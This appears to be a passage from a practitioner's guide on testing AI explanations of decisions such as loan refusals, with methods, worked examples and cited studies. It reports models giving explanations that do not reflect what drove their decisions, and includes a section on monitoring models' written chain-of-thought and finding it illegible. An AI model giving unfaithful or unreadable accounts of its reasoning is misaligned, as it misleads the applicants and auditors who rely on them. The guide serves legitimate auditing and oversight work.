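Models also tend to stick to their earlier answers. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that a model shown its own answer was biased towards keeping it, and that the bias disappeared when the researchers attributed the answer to another model. Asking a model a follow-up such as "Was that the right decision?" is therefore a weak check.

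The tester should have explanations generated at the same point as in real use. If the lender writes explanations only when applicants request them a week later, testing explanations generated together with the decision does not show what applicants will receive.

### How asking can change the decision

Asking a language model for reasons may change its decision, whereas the lender's scoring rule gives the same result either way. In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) had three models answer survey questions about affordable housing in the role of US residents. They ran 90 matched sets of prompts in three formats: choice only, choice followed by a reason, and reason followed by choice. The table shows how often the choices in each of the two formats with reasons matched the choice-only answers.

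| Model | Choice, then reason | Reason, then choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 96.4% | 79.4% |
| Phi-4 14B | 79.4% | 70.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 64.7% |

Some of the disagreement is due to chance, because the models ran with a setting that makes their output vary between runs. Chance is unlikely to explain Gemma's disagreement, since its choices almost always matched when the reason came second, but it could explain much more of Phi's. Phi's results also show why testers need to compare individual decisions. When the reason came first, 15.3% of its choices became less supportive and 14.4% became more supportive, so its average hardly changed. Similarly, a lender's approval rate could stay the same while different people got the loans.

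The effect of asking for an explanation depends on the type of model. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) asked 20 models to choose between gambles and to give either no explanation, a one-sentence explanation or a brief mathematical one. The request changed the choices of conversational models considerably, but had much less effect on models trained for mathematical reasoning. Asking can also improve decisions. Akimitsu's models were about six percentage points more accurate when asked for a complete explanation. But if the lender's live system decides without explaining, a better decision in the test is not the one the applicant received.

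Newer models have replaced most of those in these experiments, so the tester should measure how requesting an explanation affects the decisions of the system being tested. This means running every sampled file several times with the request and several times without it, and counting the decisions that differ. If decisions differ more often between the two formats than between repeated runs of the same format, the tester should leave the live decision untouched and request the explanation afterwards.

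### Repeated runs, rewording and missing answers

An AI can give different decisions and explanations for the same file, so a single run isn't enough. Ge and colleagues ran each condition ten times and found that running it 50 times made little difference to their results. Ten runs is reasonable for borderline files, and three may be enough for clear ones.

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that rewording needs a separate measurement because even a change in punctuation can alter a model's output. To measure consistency, Ge and colleagues find the gap between the highest and lowest rates at which a model picks an option across different versions of a prompt, average the gaps over all cases and subtract the result from 1. Suppose a model refuses the same file in nine out of ten runs under one wording, seven under another and six under a third. The gap is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, so consistency for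 that file is 0.7. Question order can matter just as much, so the tester should rotate the six questions or ask each in a fresh conversation.

The results should include runs that produce no usable answer. In one of Cai and colleagues' experiments, the model Mistral 7B gave complete answers in all four versions of the questionnaire for only 29 of 180 matched sets, and all 29 represented Democrats. Discarding the incomplete sets would have left only one of the study's three political groups. A tester should report how many letters were missing in each group, and distinguish failed connections, which call for another attempt, from cases where the system returned a decision without a reason.

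### What to record

Another person should be able to repeat each test from its record. The record needs:

- the complete input, including any wrong figures
- the model version and its settings
- all instructions, including hidden ones and the exact wording of the request for an explanation
- documents the system retrieved, such as the lender's credit policy, in the version it used
- tool calls, such as a query to a credit bureau, and their results
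- the decision and the explanation, unedited, with the time and run number.

Without a copy of the policy the model retrieved, nobody can tell whether a debt limit came from that policy or was made up. Results from one model version don't automatically apply to the next, and the checklist in the ICO's *Task 3* calls for a record of every model update, how the version changed and how this affected the outputs.

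An agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps, makes several decisions before anyone receives a letter. One step might read the applicant's bank statements, another calculate her debt share and a third recommend refusal. If the first step misreads €600 as €1,080, the third step's explanation can be accurate about its own recommendation without revealing the mistake. Pawar and colleagues limit their claims to single decisions within a workflow like this. The tester should label each explanation with the step it explains, check it against that step's inputs, and then check the final letter against the whole record.

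### Letters that should fail

A test of explanations can itself be faulty, so the sample needs control items whose correct verdict the tester already knows. Three are essential:

- An explanation taken from another case should fail on relevance. The two applicants must have been refused for different reasons, or the borrowed letter might be true by accident.
- An empty explanation, such as "You did not meet our criteria", should fail on clarity and relevance. Raters sometimes let these through.
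- An explanation with a planted false reason should fail on faithfulness. The tester can take the good letter and replace the missed payments with the loan purpose, keeping its length and tone.

The tester mixes these control letters, which should fail, with real ones and doesn't tell the raters which are which. If the test as a whole passes the controls, its results for the real letters are worthless. The tester should also include a few letters known to be good, because a test that fails every letter would fail the controls too.

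*Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) offers another control. It produced unfaithful explanations by withholding most of the case from the system that wrote them. A tester could similarly give a language model only the word "refused" and ask for a letter explaining the decision. The letter might be as fluent as a real one, but any correct reason in it would be there by chance.

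Testing whether an explanation reflects the model is an older idea than asking language models to explain themselves. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) warned that people who judge explanations by eye can favour compelling pictures that are insensitive to the model they are meant to explain. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI systems, requires a documented check that an explanation method gives real insight into the model.

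Automated measures need controls too. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) defines a measure's "diagnosticity" as the probability that it scores the more faithful of two explanations higher. A measure that picked the more faithful explanation in 11 of 20 pairs would score 55%, barely better than chance. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) built such pairs by editing the facts stored in models. For example, two edited models both answer that Paris is not the capital of France, one because its stored capital is Berlin and the other because its stored capital is London. The explanation that is true of one model is therefore false of the other. All seven measures they tested often failed to beat a random baseline. They used only two fairly small models, but the result is a good reason not to trust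 an automated measure until it has passed the controls.

### How many decisions are enough?

Suppose 12 of 100 randomly chosen letters fail. The true failure rate could be higher or lower than 12%, and the Wilson interval gives a plausible range for it. With p as the observed rate, n as the number of cases and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the range is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

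which comes to 13.4% ± 6.4%, or about 7% to 20%. A lender that tolerates failures in 10% of letters can't conclude from this result that it has met or missed its limit.

If a random sample of 100 letters contains no faulty ones, the fault rate among all letters could still be about 3%. At that rate, a sample of 100 would contain no faulty letters about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If the 20 cases from rare groups also contain no faulty letters, the rate for those groups could still be about 14%, so a lender with serious concerns about those applicants needs to test many more of their cases.

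These calculations assume independent cases. Twenty files run five times each are still 20 cases, because runs of the same file tend to fail together. Wu also tested 50 people, making four secret swaps of text each person had chosen, and they missed 91% of the 200 swaps. Wu calculated the interval of 86.2% to 94.2% as if the swaps were independent, but 39 people missed all four, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

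The overall failure rate from the split in the first table also needs adjusting, because the sample deliberately includes a larger share of difficult cases than the lender's real decisions. Suppose 11 of the 35 borderline letters fail and only one of the other 65 does, giving an unadjusted rate of 12%. If borderline cases make up a tenth of real decisions, the estimated overall rate is 0.1 × 31.4% + 0.9 × 1.5%, or about 4.5%. The lender should report the borderline rate as well, since nearly a third of those letters failed and their recipients were the applicants closest to a different result.

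## Testing whether readers understand the explanation

People often think they understand something when they don't, so asking readers whether the collected letters are clear is not enough. Psychologists Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth: people feel they know how a bicycle or a zip works until someone asks them to explain it in detail. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes a similar finding about AI by Chromik and colleagues, whose participants felt they understood a system after reading its explanations but did poorly at predicting its decisions in new cases. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) adds that those participants rated their own understanding lower after the test.

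Most loan applicants are new to AI, and such people may be especially easy to satisfy with an explanation. A survey of user studies, *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), cites research in which people new to AI gained less from explanations than experts did but were more likely to feel satisfied without good reason.

Researchers still use self-reports. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), explanations written by language models raised people's ratings of how well they understood an AI's decisions and how much they trusted it. Neither rating shows whether people understood correctly. A complaint that a letter is confusing is worth acting on, but a reader's statement that it was clear is weak evidence that they understood it.

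### A quiz for the refused loan

A stronger test is to have the intended readers answer questions using only the explanation. The questions should cover what the system decided, which facts it used, and what would have changed the result. Some should also cover points the explanation leaves open, because readers tend to fill such gaps themselves.

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested how well 200 people in the UK understood explanations of a prediction about disease risk. Most of them knew little or nothing about machine learning. Each person saw four types of explanation. For each type, they judged one statement about information it contained and one about information it didn't, choosing between "true", "false" and "cannot infer from the explanation".

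When asked about information the explanation contained, 85% of people answered correctly for a chart showing how two inputs changed the prediction, 68% for a ranking of inputs by importance, 53% for a counterfactual and 50% for the model itself. When asked about information it left out, people did best with counterfactuals, but only 39% answered correctly, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among three answers. With the ranking, people who wrongly thought they could infer an answer were more confident than those who realised they couldn't. Some people may dislike choosing "cannot infer", which would make the problem look worse than it is. Even so, people over-interpreted the chart and the ranking most, although they understood those two best.

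The quiz below applies this method to the lender's good and technical letters, with invented results. Twenty people read each letter, and no one reads both, because the good letter would help them understand the technical one. The readers stand in for the applicant, know that she earns €2,400 a month, and can look at the letter as they answer. The first three questions are open, and the others offer "yes", "no" and "the letter doesn't say".

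| Question | Correct answer | Good letter: correct out of 20 | Technical letter: correct out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. What did the lender decide? | It refused the loan | 20 | 14 |
| 2. What counted against you? | Debt payments, missed payments and less than twelve months in the job | 18 | 2 |
| 3. How much does the lender think you pay on debts each month? | €1,080 | 19 | 3 |
| 4. With debt payments of €650 and everything else the same, would it have approved the loan? | Yes | 17 | 4 |
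| 5. With a full year in your job and everything else the same, would it have approved the loan? | No | 16 | 3 |
| 6. If you apply next year with debt payments of €696, will it approve the loan? | The letter doesn't say | 9 | 15 |

If the tester had set a pass mark of 16 for each question in advance, the technical letter would fail on the first five questions with these readers. Auditors would need a separate test.

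The 15 correct answers to question 6 from readers of the technical letter are misleading, because people who can't follow a letter tend to choose "the letter doesn't say", which is the correct answer here. The tester should count that answer only for readers who also answered question 2 correctly.

The good letter fails question 6 because many readers mistook a statement about this decision for a promise about the next one. The lender could add "We can't promise the same result for a new application" and test the letter again with new readers. The letter only just passes question 5, which 16 of 20 readers answered correctly, giving a Wilson interval of 58% to 92%. A test with 20 readers can reveal a bad letter, but being sure that a letter is good requires more readers.

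The quiz tests only whether readers understood the letter, so the fluent letter needs its own answer key. In that key, the correct answer to question 2 is the holiday.

### What makes an explanation unclear

Readers' wrong answers often point to the words that confused them. These are common faults, with a clearer version of each:

| Fault | Unclear | Clearer |
|---|---|---|
| Undefined technical term | "Your DTI was too high." | "Your debt payments were too high for your income." |
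| Raw score without a scale | "Your score was 20." | "Your score was 20, and you needed 36." |
| Excessive length | Four pages, with the reasons on page three | The reasons in the first paragraph, with details below |
| Hidden negation | "We could not disregard the lack of a twelve-month job record." | "You have been in your job for less than twelve months, and this counted against you." |
| Missing link between fact and result | "You have been in your job for seven months. We cannot approve your loan." | "Because you have been in your job for less than twelve months, you lost 15 points." |
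| Overstated certainty | "Your income is €2,400 a month", when software estimated it | "We estimated your income at €2,400 a month from your bank statements." |
| Absent certainty | "Your debts may have played a part." | "Your debt payments took off 45 points." |

Language models can add jargon of their own. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) gives an example in the style of Anthropic's Claude models: "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land." This means that only owners can add changes to a shared software project. A list of banned abbreviations wouldn't catch this sentence, because it uses ordinary words in an unusual way.

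Longer explanations can also get higher ratings without helping readers. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) warns that more explanatory material may make people trust a system more without understanding it better.

Feature attributions are particularly likely to leave out links in the reasoning. *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* (2023) classes lists of features as only clues to how a system works, and notes that a table of weights doesn't help much on its own. An applicant with seven months in their job can't tell from "Time in job: −15" whether that was too short or too long.

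### What readability formulas measure

Readability formulas are cheap enough to run on every letter. One of the best known, the Flesch Reading Ease score, is

206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

Higher scores mean easier text, and people usually treat 60 to 70 as plain English. The empty letter, "You did not meet our criteria", has six words and nine syllables in one sentence. Its score is 206.835 − 6.09 − 126.9, or about 74, which counts as easy to read even though the letter contains nothing specific to the applicant's case.

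The formula detects long sentences and long words, which make many official letters hard to read, but it misses most of the faults in the table. Shuffling the words within each sentence leaves the score unchanged, and changing "we would have approved" to "we would not have approved" barely affects it. Because the formula uses averages, a four-page letter can score as well as a four-line one. Short abbreviations such as "DTI" may count as easy words. A poor score is therefore a good reason to rewrite a letter, but readers may still not understand a letter that scores well.

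### Experiments with empty explanations

Researchers call an explanation "placebic" if it looks like a reason but contains no information. The idea comes from *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). In the best known of its three field experiments, an experimenter asked people at a library copying machine to let her go first. When she had five pages to copy, 60% agreed if she gave no reason, 94% if she said she was in a rush, and 93% if she gave the empty reason that she had to make copies.

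When she had twenty pages, 24% of people agreed whether she gave an empty reason or none, and 42% agreed when she gave the real one. This part of the result matters more for loans, because it suggests that people examine reasons more carefully when more is at stake. The groups were small, some with only about fifteen people.

In *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), Folkes partly replicated the experiment and found that people complied less when the stated reason was within the asker's control, which implies that they were paying some attention to its meaning. *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, notes that more than 1,500 works have cited the original experiment, often without scepticism.

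Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, applied the idea to software. Thirty people used a prototype that recommended food, and received either no explanation, an empty one or a real one. The researchers concluded that empty explanations may produce levels of trust similar to real ones. With about ten people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference in trust.

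Later results are mixed. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues gave people plausible but unfaithful explanations of predictions about Eurovision songs, and fewer of them followed the AI than in a group given no explanations. Bad explanations don't always persuade people, but it matters more to a tester whether readers rate them lower than good ones.

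Shymanski and colleagues tested this with 189 people in the US, divided into three groups of 63. Participants chose the age at which someone should start drawing a state pension to receive the most money overall. Everyone practised on ten cases and saw the right answers, and two of the groups also received explanations. One group got empty explanations, such as that starting at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run". The other got useful ones, such as that the person would live a long time and should therefore start later, for higher monthly payments. Everyone then did ten more cases without help.

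| Group | Average error in the test, in years |
|---|---|
| No explanation | 2.87 |
| Empty explanation | 3.05 |
| Useful explanation | 2.52 |

People did clearly better with useful explanations than with empty ones (p = 0.0025), but the advantage over no explanation was less certain (p = 0.073). The groups given useful and empty explanations were equally satisfied with the AI, to within half a point on a seven-point scale, so a tester who relied on satisfaction alone would have rated the empty explanations as highly as the useful ones. Satisfaction had almost no relationship with test errors (a correlation of −0.07, where −1 would be a perfect match between higher ratings and fewer errors). People's ratings of whether the explanations had helped them understand were more closely related to errors (−0.32), but still accounted for only about a tenth of the variation. The experiment measured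 how well people learned a task, which is harder than understanding one letter, so the figures may not apply exactly to letters.

### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning, often at length, before they answer. A loan applicant would rarely see this text, called a chain of thought, but a developer or auditor may read it to find out why the model refused the loan. Few people could read thousands of these texts and answer quiz questions about them.

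*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to score each chain of thought from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage, following written criteria. Legibility measures whether the person who asked the question could follow the reasoning without help. Coverage measures whether the text contains all the reasoning that person would need to reach the same answer.

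In the examples, the question is the length of the longest side of a right triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4. "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5" gets 4 for legibility but 2 for coverage, because it doesn't show where the 25 came from. A full derivation in German, in reply to an English question, gets 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage. In the loan case, "Debts 45%, two missed payments, seven months in job: score 20, refuse" would be perfectly legible to a loan officer but would lose marks for coverage, because it leaves out the deductions and the pass mark of 36.

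Emmons and colleagues tested the judge by deliberately damaging good texts. Encoding the texts or filling them with nonsense words cut legibility to between 0% and 50% of the maximum, and removing steps lowered coverage. They then scored five models on hard problems, where legibility averaged 97% or more and coverage 95% or more. The averages include only problems the models solved, because failed attempts tend to contain muddled reasoning. A lender can't leave out wrong decisions, since those are the ones it most needs to explain. Neither score measures faithfulness, and on an easy task the model may not have needed the reasoning it wrote.

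*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) found nonsensical passages in the reasoning of leading models, and accuracy fell considerably when Jose removed them, according to Sullivan and Koller. This suggests that the models were using text people couldn't read. But when the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist repeated the DeepSeek-R1 test with a different hosting company, in *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, the average illegibility score fell from 4.3 to 2.3, and the share of texts scoring 7 or more fell from 20% to zero. The model also answered more questions correctly, so a faulty set-up at the first host probably caused much of the gibberish. Jose accepted that his paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims, but he still thinks the finding that models make some use of illegible text is interesting. Testers should therefore record which company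 hosts a model as well as its version.

The problem hasn't gone away. Sullivan and Koller reproduce an unintelligible passage from the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5, and argue that training which rewards only correct answers does nothing to keep a model's reasoning readable. In their experiments, the reasoning of two of three models became harder to follow after such training than after training on worked examples. This didn't happen with the third, which could already do much of the task. All three were far smaller than the models a lender would use.

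*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) tested usefulness more directly by giving weaker models part of a stronger model's reasoning and checking whether they could finish the problem. Across about 84,000 texts from 12 models, the more accurate models tended to write slightly less helpful reasoning (a correlation of −0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate but ranked eleventh for helpfulness, although Emmons and colleagues had given it 99.7% for legibility and 96.7% for coverage. The results probably differ because a capable judge automatically fills in missing steps. The weaker models aren't people, but this difference is a good reason to have some human auditors try to follow the reasoning too.

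Roytburg and colleagues left out GPT-5, Claude and Gemini because their developers release only summaries of the reasoning. If a lender uses such a model, the tester can't measure the legibility or coverage of its actual reasoning. The tester can still quiz auditors on the summary, as with any other explanation.

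## Testing whether the explanation is specific to the decision

An explanation is not specific to a decision if it would fit many other cases equally well. If a lender tells an applicant, "We refuse people whose finances don't meet our standards," the explanation is clear, but it fits everyone the lender turns down.

An explanation can reuse wording and still be specific to the decision. The lender's good letter could be a template that software fills in with each applicant's figures, and it would still differ wherever the applicants' cases differ. Meeting a legal requirement for specific reasons doesn't guarantee this kind of specificity, since "length of employment" can satisfy Regulation B and also fits thousands of people. Testing whether a specific reason is true of the system requires separate experiments.

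### Forms of non-specific explanation

| Form | Credit | Hiring | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restating the result | "You did not qualify for this loan." | "You were not among our top candidates." | "The patient is high-risk because her risk score is high." |
| Citing policy without facts | "Our lending policy required us to refuse." | "We ranked everyone against the job requirements." | "This ranking follows the triage protocol." |
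| Listing every input | "We considered your income, debts, missed payments, time in job and loan purpose." | "We considered your education, experience, skills and references." | "Based on age, pulse, temperature and 37 other readings." |
| Naming a category where the reader needs a value | "Credit history." | "Experience." | "Abnormal blood test." |
| Giving a general truth | "People with high debts miss more payments." | "Experienced staff settle in faster." | "Infections are more dangerous in old age." |
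| Answering a different question | "We check our system for accuracy every year." | "We advertise new vacancies every month." | "Sepsis is a severe reaction to an infection." |

All of these statements could be true, so checking the facts won't catch them. The flaw is especially easy to miss in a list of every input because the list looks thorough, but our applicant couldn't tell from it that her loan purpose had no effect. "Credit history" might mean two missed payments or no history at all, and she would need to respond differently to each.

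### How often models write them

Most measurements come from software that recommends hotels, films or restaurants. *Personalized Prompt Learning for Explainable Recommendation* (2022) reports that some methods gave exactly the same explanation for many different recommendations. It measures this with the unique sentence ratio, the number of different sentences divided by the number of explanations. In *FIRE*, Sani, Meskin and colleagues (2025) found ratios between 0.05 and 0.53 for four existing systems, compared with 0.98 for reviews written by people. For a guest who had written about taking the boat into town, several systems produced "the pool is nice" or something similar.

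A high ratio doesn't guarantee specific explanations. Sani and colleagues' own system scored between 0.91 and 0.99, yet it produced sentences such as "This accommodation may not meet your expectations for quality and reliable service", which could apply to almost any disappointing hotel. A lender could get a perfect ratio by putting each applicant's name in an otherwise identical sentence.

Comparing the factors that the letters cite is more informative. *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers* (2024) makes a similar comparison for explanations made up of training examples. It takes random pairs and divides the number of items they share by the number of distinct items across both. If one letter cites debts and missed payments and another cites debts and time in job, they share one factor out of three, an overlap of 0.33. A high average isn't automatically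 a failure, because many applicants may have been refused for the same reason. Using the lender's simple rule, the tester can calculate the overlap between the factors that actually lost applicants points and check whether the letters are more alike than the decisions.

Language models also give vague reasons. Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025), in *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?*, had four small open models choose items for groups of four invented people and explain the procedure to a layperson. With 25 items to choose from, 76.2% of Llama 3.1 8B's explanations cited popularity without defining it, compared with 2.2% of Phi4's. With 75 items, Llama's share fell to 23.0%, while the share of its explanations that mentioned using similarity between users or items rose from 26.2% to 74.8%. Similarity is a more specific reason than undefined popularity, but the experiment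 didn't check whether the model had used it.

Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, used another language model to assess how four models explained their image classifications. Free-text explanations averaged 4.95 out of 5 for comprehensibility but only 3.73 for specificity. Making the models list visible features and check them against if-then rules raised specificity to 4.14. None of these experiments involved loans, jobs or patients, so they show that the problem is common, but a lender can't use them to estimate how often it would occur.

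Readers' ratings of specificity are an unreliable substitute for testing it. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), longer explanations tended to get higher ratings from both people and language models (correlations of 0.46 and 0.51). The human raters also preferred a set of explanations whose claims about the user's preferences and how the system worked could not have been correct.

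### The matching test

If an explanation is specific, a reader should be able to tell which case it belongs to.

1. Choose four cases with the same result, so that the result doesn't give the answer away.
2. Make them alike in details that had no effect on the decision, and different in those that did.
3. Remove names and reference numbers from the explanation for one of them.
4. Ask a reader which of the four files it explains.
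5. Repeat with new letters and readers, and compare the share of correct answers with the 25% expected from guessing.

Here are four files that the lender refused. All four applicants wanted the money for a holiday.

| File | Debts as share of income | Missed payments | Time in job | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (our applicant) | 45% | 2 | 7 months | 20 |
| B | 70% | 0 | 5 years | 30 |
| C | 20% | 5 | 3 years | 30 |
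| D | 50% | 0 | 4 months | 35 |

The empty letter fits all four, so readers can only guess. If A's letter says only "Your debts are too high for your income", many readers will probably choose B, and accuracy could fall below 25%. The good letter is easy to match because the reader can look up €1,080 in the files. A stricter version of the test removes the amounts too. The letter then mentions only debts, missed payments and less than twelve months in the job, and only A fits all three.

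The fluent letter shows why irrelevant details have to match across the files. If A alone had mentioned a holiday, every reader could match the letter to her file, and the letter would pass the test because of a detail that had no effect on the score.

Suppose 20 people each read a different letter. If they all guess among the four files, nine or more will be right about 4% of the time, so nine correct answers is reasonable evidence that the letters contain some information about their cases. But readers should get about half the answers right even if each letter fits two of the four files equally well, so a lender that wants letters to fit only one file needs a much higher pass mark, such as 16 out of 20.

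The closest published test is in *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), a set of experiments with nearly 1,000 participants. People saw four predictions for one image, each with an explanation, and had to pick the correct prediction. They were right only about 40% of the time, against 25% by chance. In tasks with one prediction at a time, people found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing, which is a good reason to make readers choose between cases. In *Specificity measures and reference* (2018), measures of a description's specificity predicted how accurately and quickly people identified the thing described. Neither paper asked people to match decision letters to case files, so the matching test is a proposal that still needs a validation study.

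### The paired-case test

This test uses the sample's pairs of files that differ in one input, and checks whether the explanation changes with that input.

1. Copy a file and change one decisive input, meaning one that changes the result.
2. Write down how the explanation should change before reading either version.
3. Collect the decision and explanation for both files several times.
4. Check whether the stated reasons changed as expected and the others stayed the same.
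5. Repeat with an input that has no effect, as a control.

For our applicant, the pairs might be:

| Change to her file | Score | Expected change in the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Two missed payments become none | 20 → 40 | The refusal cites missed payments; the approval doesn't count any against her |
| Seven months in the job become twelve | 20 → 35 | The lender still refuses, but time in job is no longer a reason |
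| Holiday becomes home repairs | 20 → 20 | None |

Changing the applicant's time in job doesn't alter the result, but it gives a useful extra pair to compare. When a refusal becomes an approval, even empty letters will differ because they report different results. When the lender refuses both applications, any relevant difference between the letters must come from the input. The empty letter fails because it stays the same, and the fluent letter fails because its reason changes with the loan purpose while the score doesn't.

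Software can search explanations for mentions of the changed input, but people should check the results. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) searched 8,464 explanations for references to a cue. On the main model tested, 35 of 41 hits were genuine, and all six false ones came from a task whose subject involved the same kind of word. Across all the explanations, the search missed eight genuine mentions, seven of them because a length limit had cut off the text just before the key word. A tester should therefore let the system finish its explanations and read at least a sample of those the search flagged and those it did not.

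*Explanation as a Defense of Recommendation* (2021) used a related comparison, testing whether people could tell two recommended restaurants apart by reading their explanations. Those restaurants differed in many ways, whereas a paired-case test changes only one input. Using paired cases to measure specificity is therefore also a proposal without its own validation study.

### The contrast test

When our applicant asks "Why did you refuse me?", she probably means "Why did you refuse me instead of approving me?" In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of research from philosophy and the social sciences, Miller (2017) argues that people generally ask why one thing happened rather than another, even when they don't mention the alternative.

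The alternative determines which reasons are useful. Miller gives the example of a system that classifies one insect as a fly and another as a beetle. Both have six legs, so "it has six legs" can't explain why the first one isn't a beetle. The number of eyes can explain it, because in the example the fly has five and the beetle has two. To explain why P happened rather than Q, one has to cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case where P didn't happen. The philosopher Peter Lipton called this requirement the Difference Condition.

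The tester first writes down the alternative decision, such as approving a loan, shortlisting a job applicant or giving a patient lower priority. The tester then finds or constructs similar cases that received that decision and crosses out every stated reason that is equally true of them. The explanation passes if the remaining reasons include the difference that mattered and it is clear which way that difference counted.

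Suppose an approved applicant has the same 45% debts and seven months in her job as our applicant, but no missed payments, and scores 40. "Your debts are 45% of your income" can't explain why the two got different results. It could explain why our applicant's result differed from that of someone with two missed payments, seven months in the job and 20% debts, who scores 45. The good letter passes both comparisons, but a letter that mentions only debts fails the first, so the tester should use several comparisons.

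The contrast test is also needed to catch explanations that copy the whole file. These explanations are easy to match to the right case and change whenever an input changes, but they don't show which inputs led to the refusal.

Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues similarly measured whether an explanation names features that distinguish the chosen class from the others, which they call local discriminativeness. Free-text explanations averaged 3.69 out of 5. Across all explanation types, the score fell from 3.86 with two possible classes to 3.40 with four, and it was the only quality score to fall significantly. The judge's scores correlated reasonably well (0.66) with those of three researchers on a sample of 192 trials. This is some support for scoring contrasts, but the study used images and did not show that the method is reliable for loan or hiring decisions.

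Contrasts have a practical advantage for complex systems. *Explainable AI* (2017) points out that a complete answer to a contrastive question requires only the difference between two cases, not knowledge of every cause.

### How many reasons to expect

Miller finds that people rarely expect a complete list of causes and usually select one or two. A story of a few paragraphs about a fatal car accident can contain more than 20 events and 30 causes, all relevant, but people use only a few of them to explain the accident. They favour unusual causes. Faulty seals are a better explanation for the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger than oxygen in the atmosphere, which is present at every launch. Miller also reports that statistical generalisations are unsatisfying unless a cause accompanies them, which counts against telling an applicant that people like her often default.

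The way people explain things to each other is a good argument against listing every input, but one or two reasons may not be enough for someone who has to rely on a letter. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) examined seven sets of rules from computer access control and US benefits. In one example, a family applying for public housing has too many assets and also owns a suitable home. Either fact rules them out, so a letter that mentions only the assets is true and specific, but the family could reduce its assets and be refused again. In six of the seven sets, when two or more such reasons applied, fixing any single one left the person refused in at least 95% of cases.

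A sensible minimum is therefore to give enough reasons to account for the result. For our applicant, either debts or missed payments would be enough, because removing either one would have got her approved. The applicant with 60% debts, five missed payments and a new job scored −25, 61 points short of approval. No single factor lowered her score by that much, but any two together did, so her letter should give at least two. If factors not listed in the letter also counted, it should mention that there were others.

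For most loan letters, this means one to three reasons. The official commentary on Regulation B sets no fixed number, but states that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

### Brevity, privacy, secrecy and gaming

Specific explanations need not be long, though organisations sometimes object that they are. "Your debt payments take 45% of your income" has eight words, while "After careful consideration, your application did not meet our current lending criteria" has twelve. It is harder to be both specific and brief when many reasons apply. In Arunkumar V's experiments, asking models to name every rule behind a refusal made their explanations more useful. But the smaller open models then cited 4.6 facts on average instead of 3.3, and for ten of eleven models, a larger share of the facts they cited was irrelevant.

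How short an explanation should be is partly a matter of taste. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), 12 people and three model judges assessed 24 explanations of software failures. The model judges passed about 90% for brevity, while the people passed only 58% and never agreed unanimously. A lender can avoid much of this disagreement by putting the main reasons first, within a word limit, and the details below.

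Privacy is a better reason for leaving something out. If a company tells a job applicant that a rival had ten years' experience, it reveals something about the rival. It could instead state how much experience the job required and how much the applicant had. Where other people's data are part of the explanation, the Court of Justice's procedure for trade secrets also applies, according to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), so an authority or court decides how much to disclose. The matching test can run invented files through the real system, so that readers don't see anyone's actual finances.

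The good letter reveals most of our lender's scoring rule, so trade secrets are a concern. The lender could leave out the points, and the letter would still pass all three tests if it kept the three facts, whether each counted for or against the applicant, and the €696 figure. Someone who collected enough letters might still work out the rule. But the applicant's debts are not the lender's secret, and the lender can keep its weights confidential without hiding which facts counted.

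Specific reasons can also help people game a system. An applicant might move a debt into a relative's name to get below 29%, which would improve her score without making her more likely to repay. The lender can reduce this risk by checking the facts it relies on, and it has no reason to worry if she pays off the debt. Withholding reasons is easier to justify when the reader may be an attacker. Arunkumar V notes that listing every reason for refusing access to a computer system can help someone probe its defences, but argues that the balance is different for benefits, where an incomplete explanation can waste an applicant's time and money. Benefits letters should name every reason or at least disclose that more than one applies.

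## Testing whether the stated factors drove the decision

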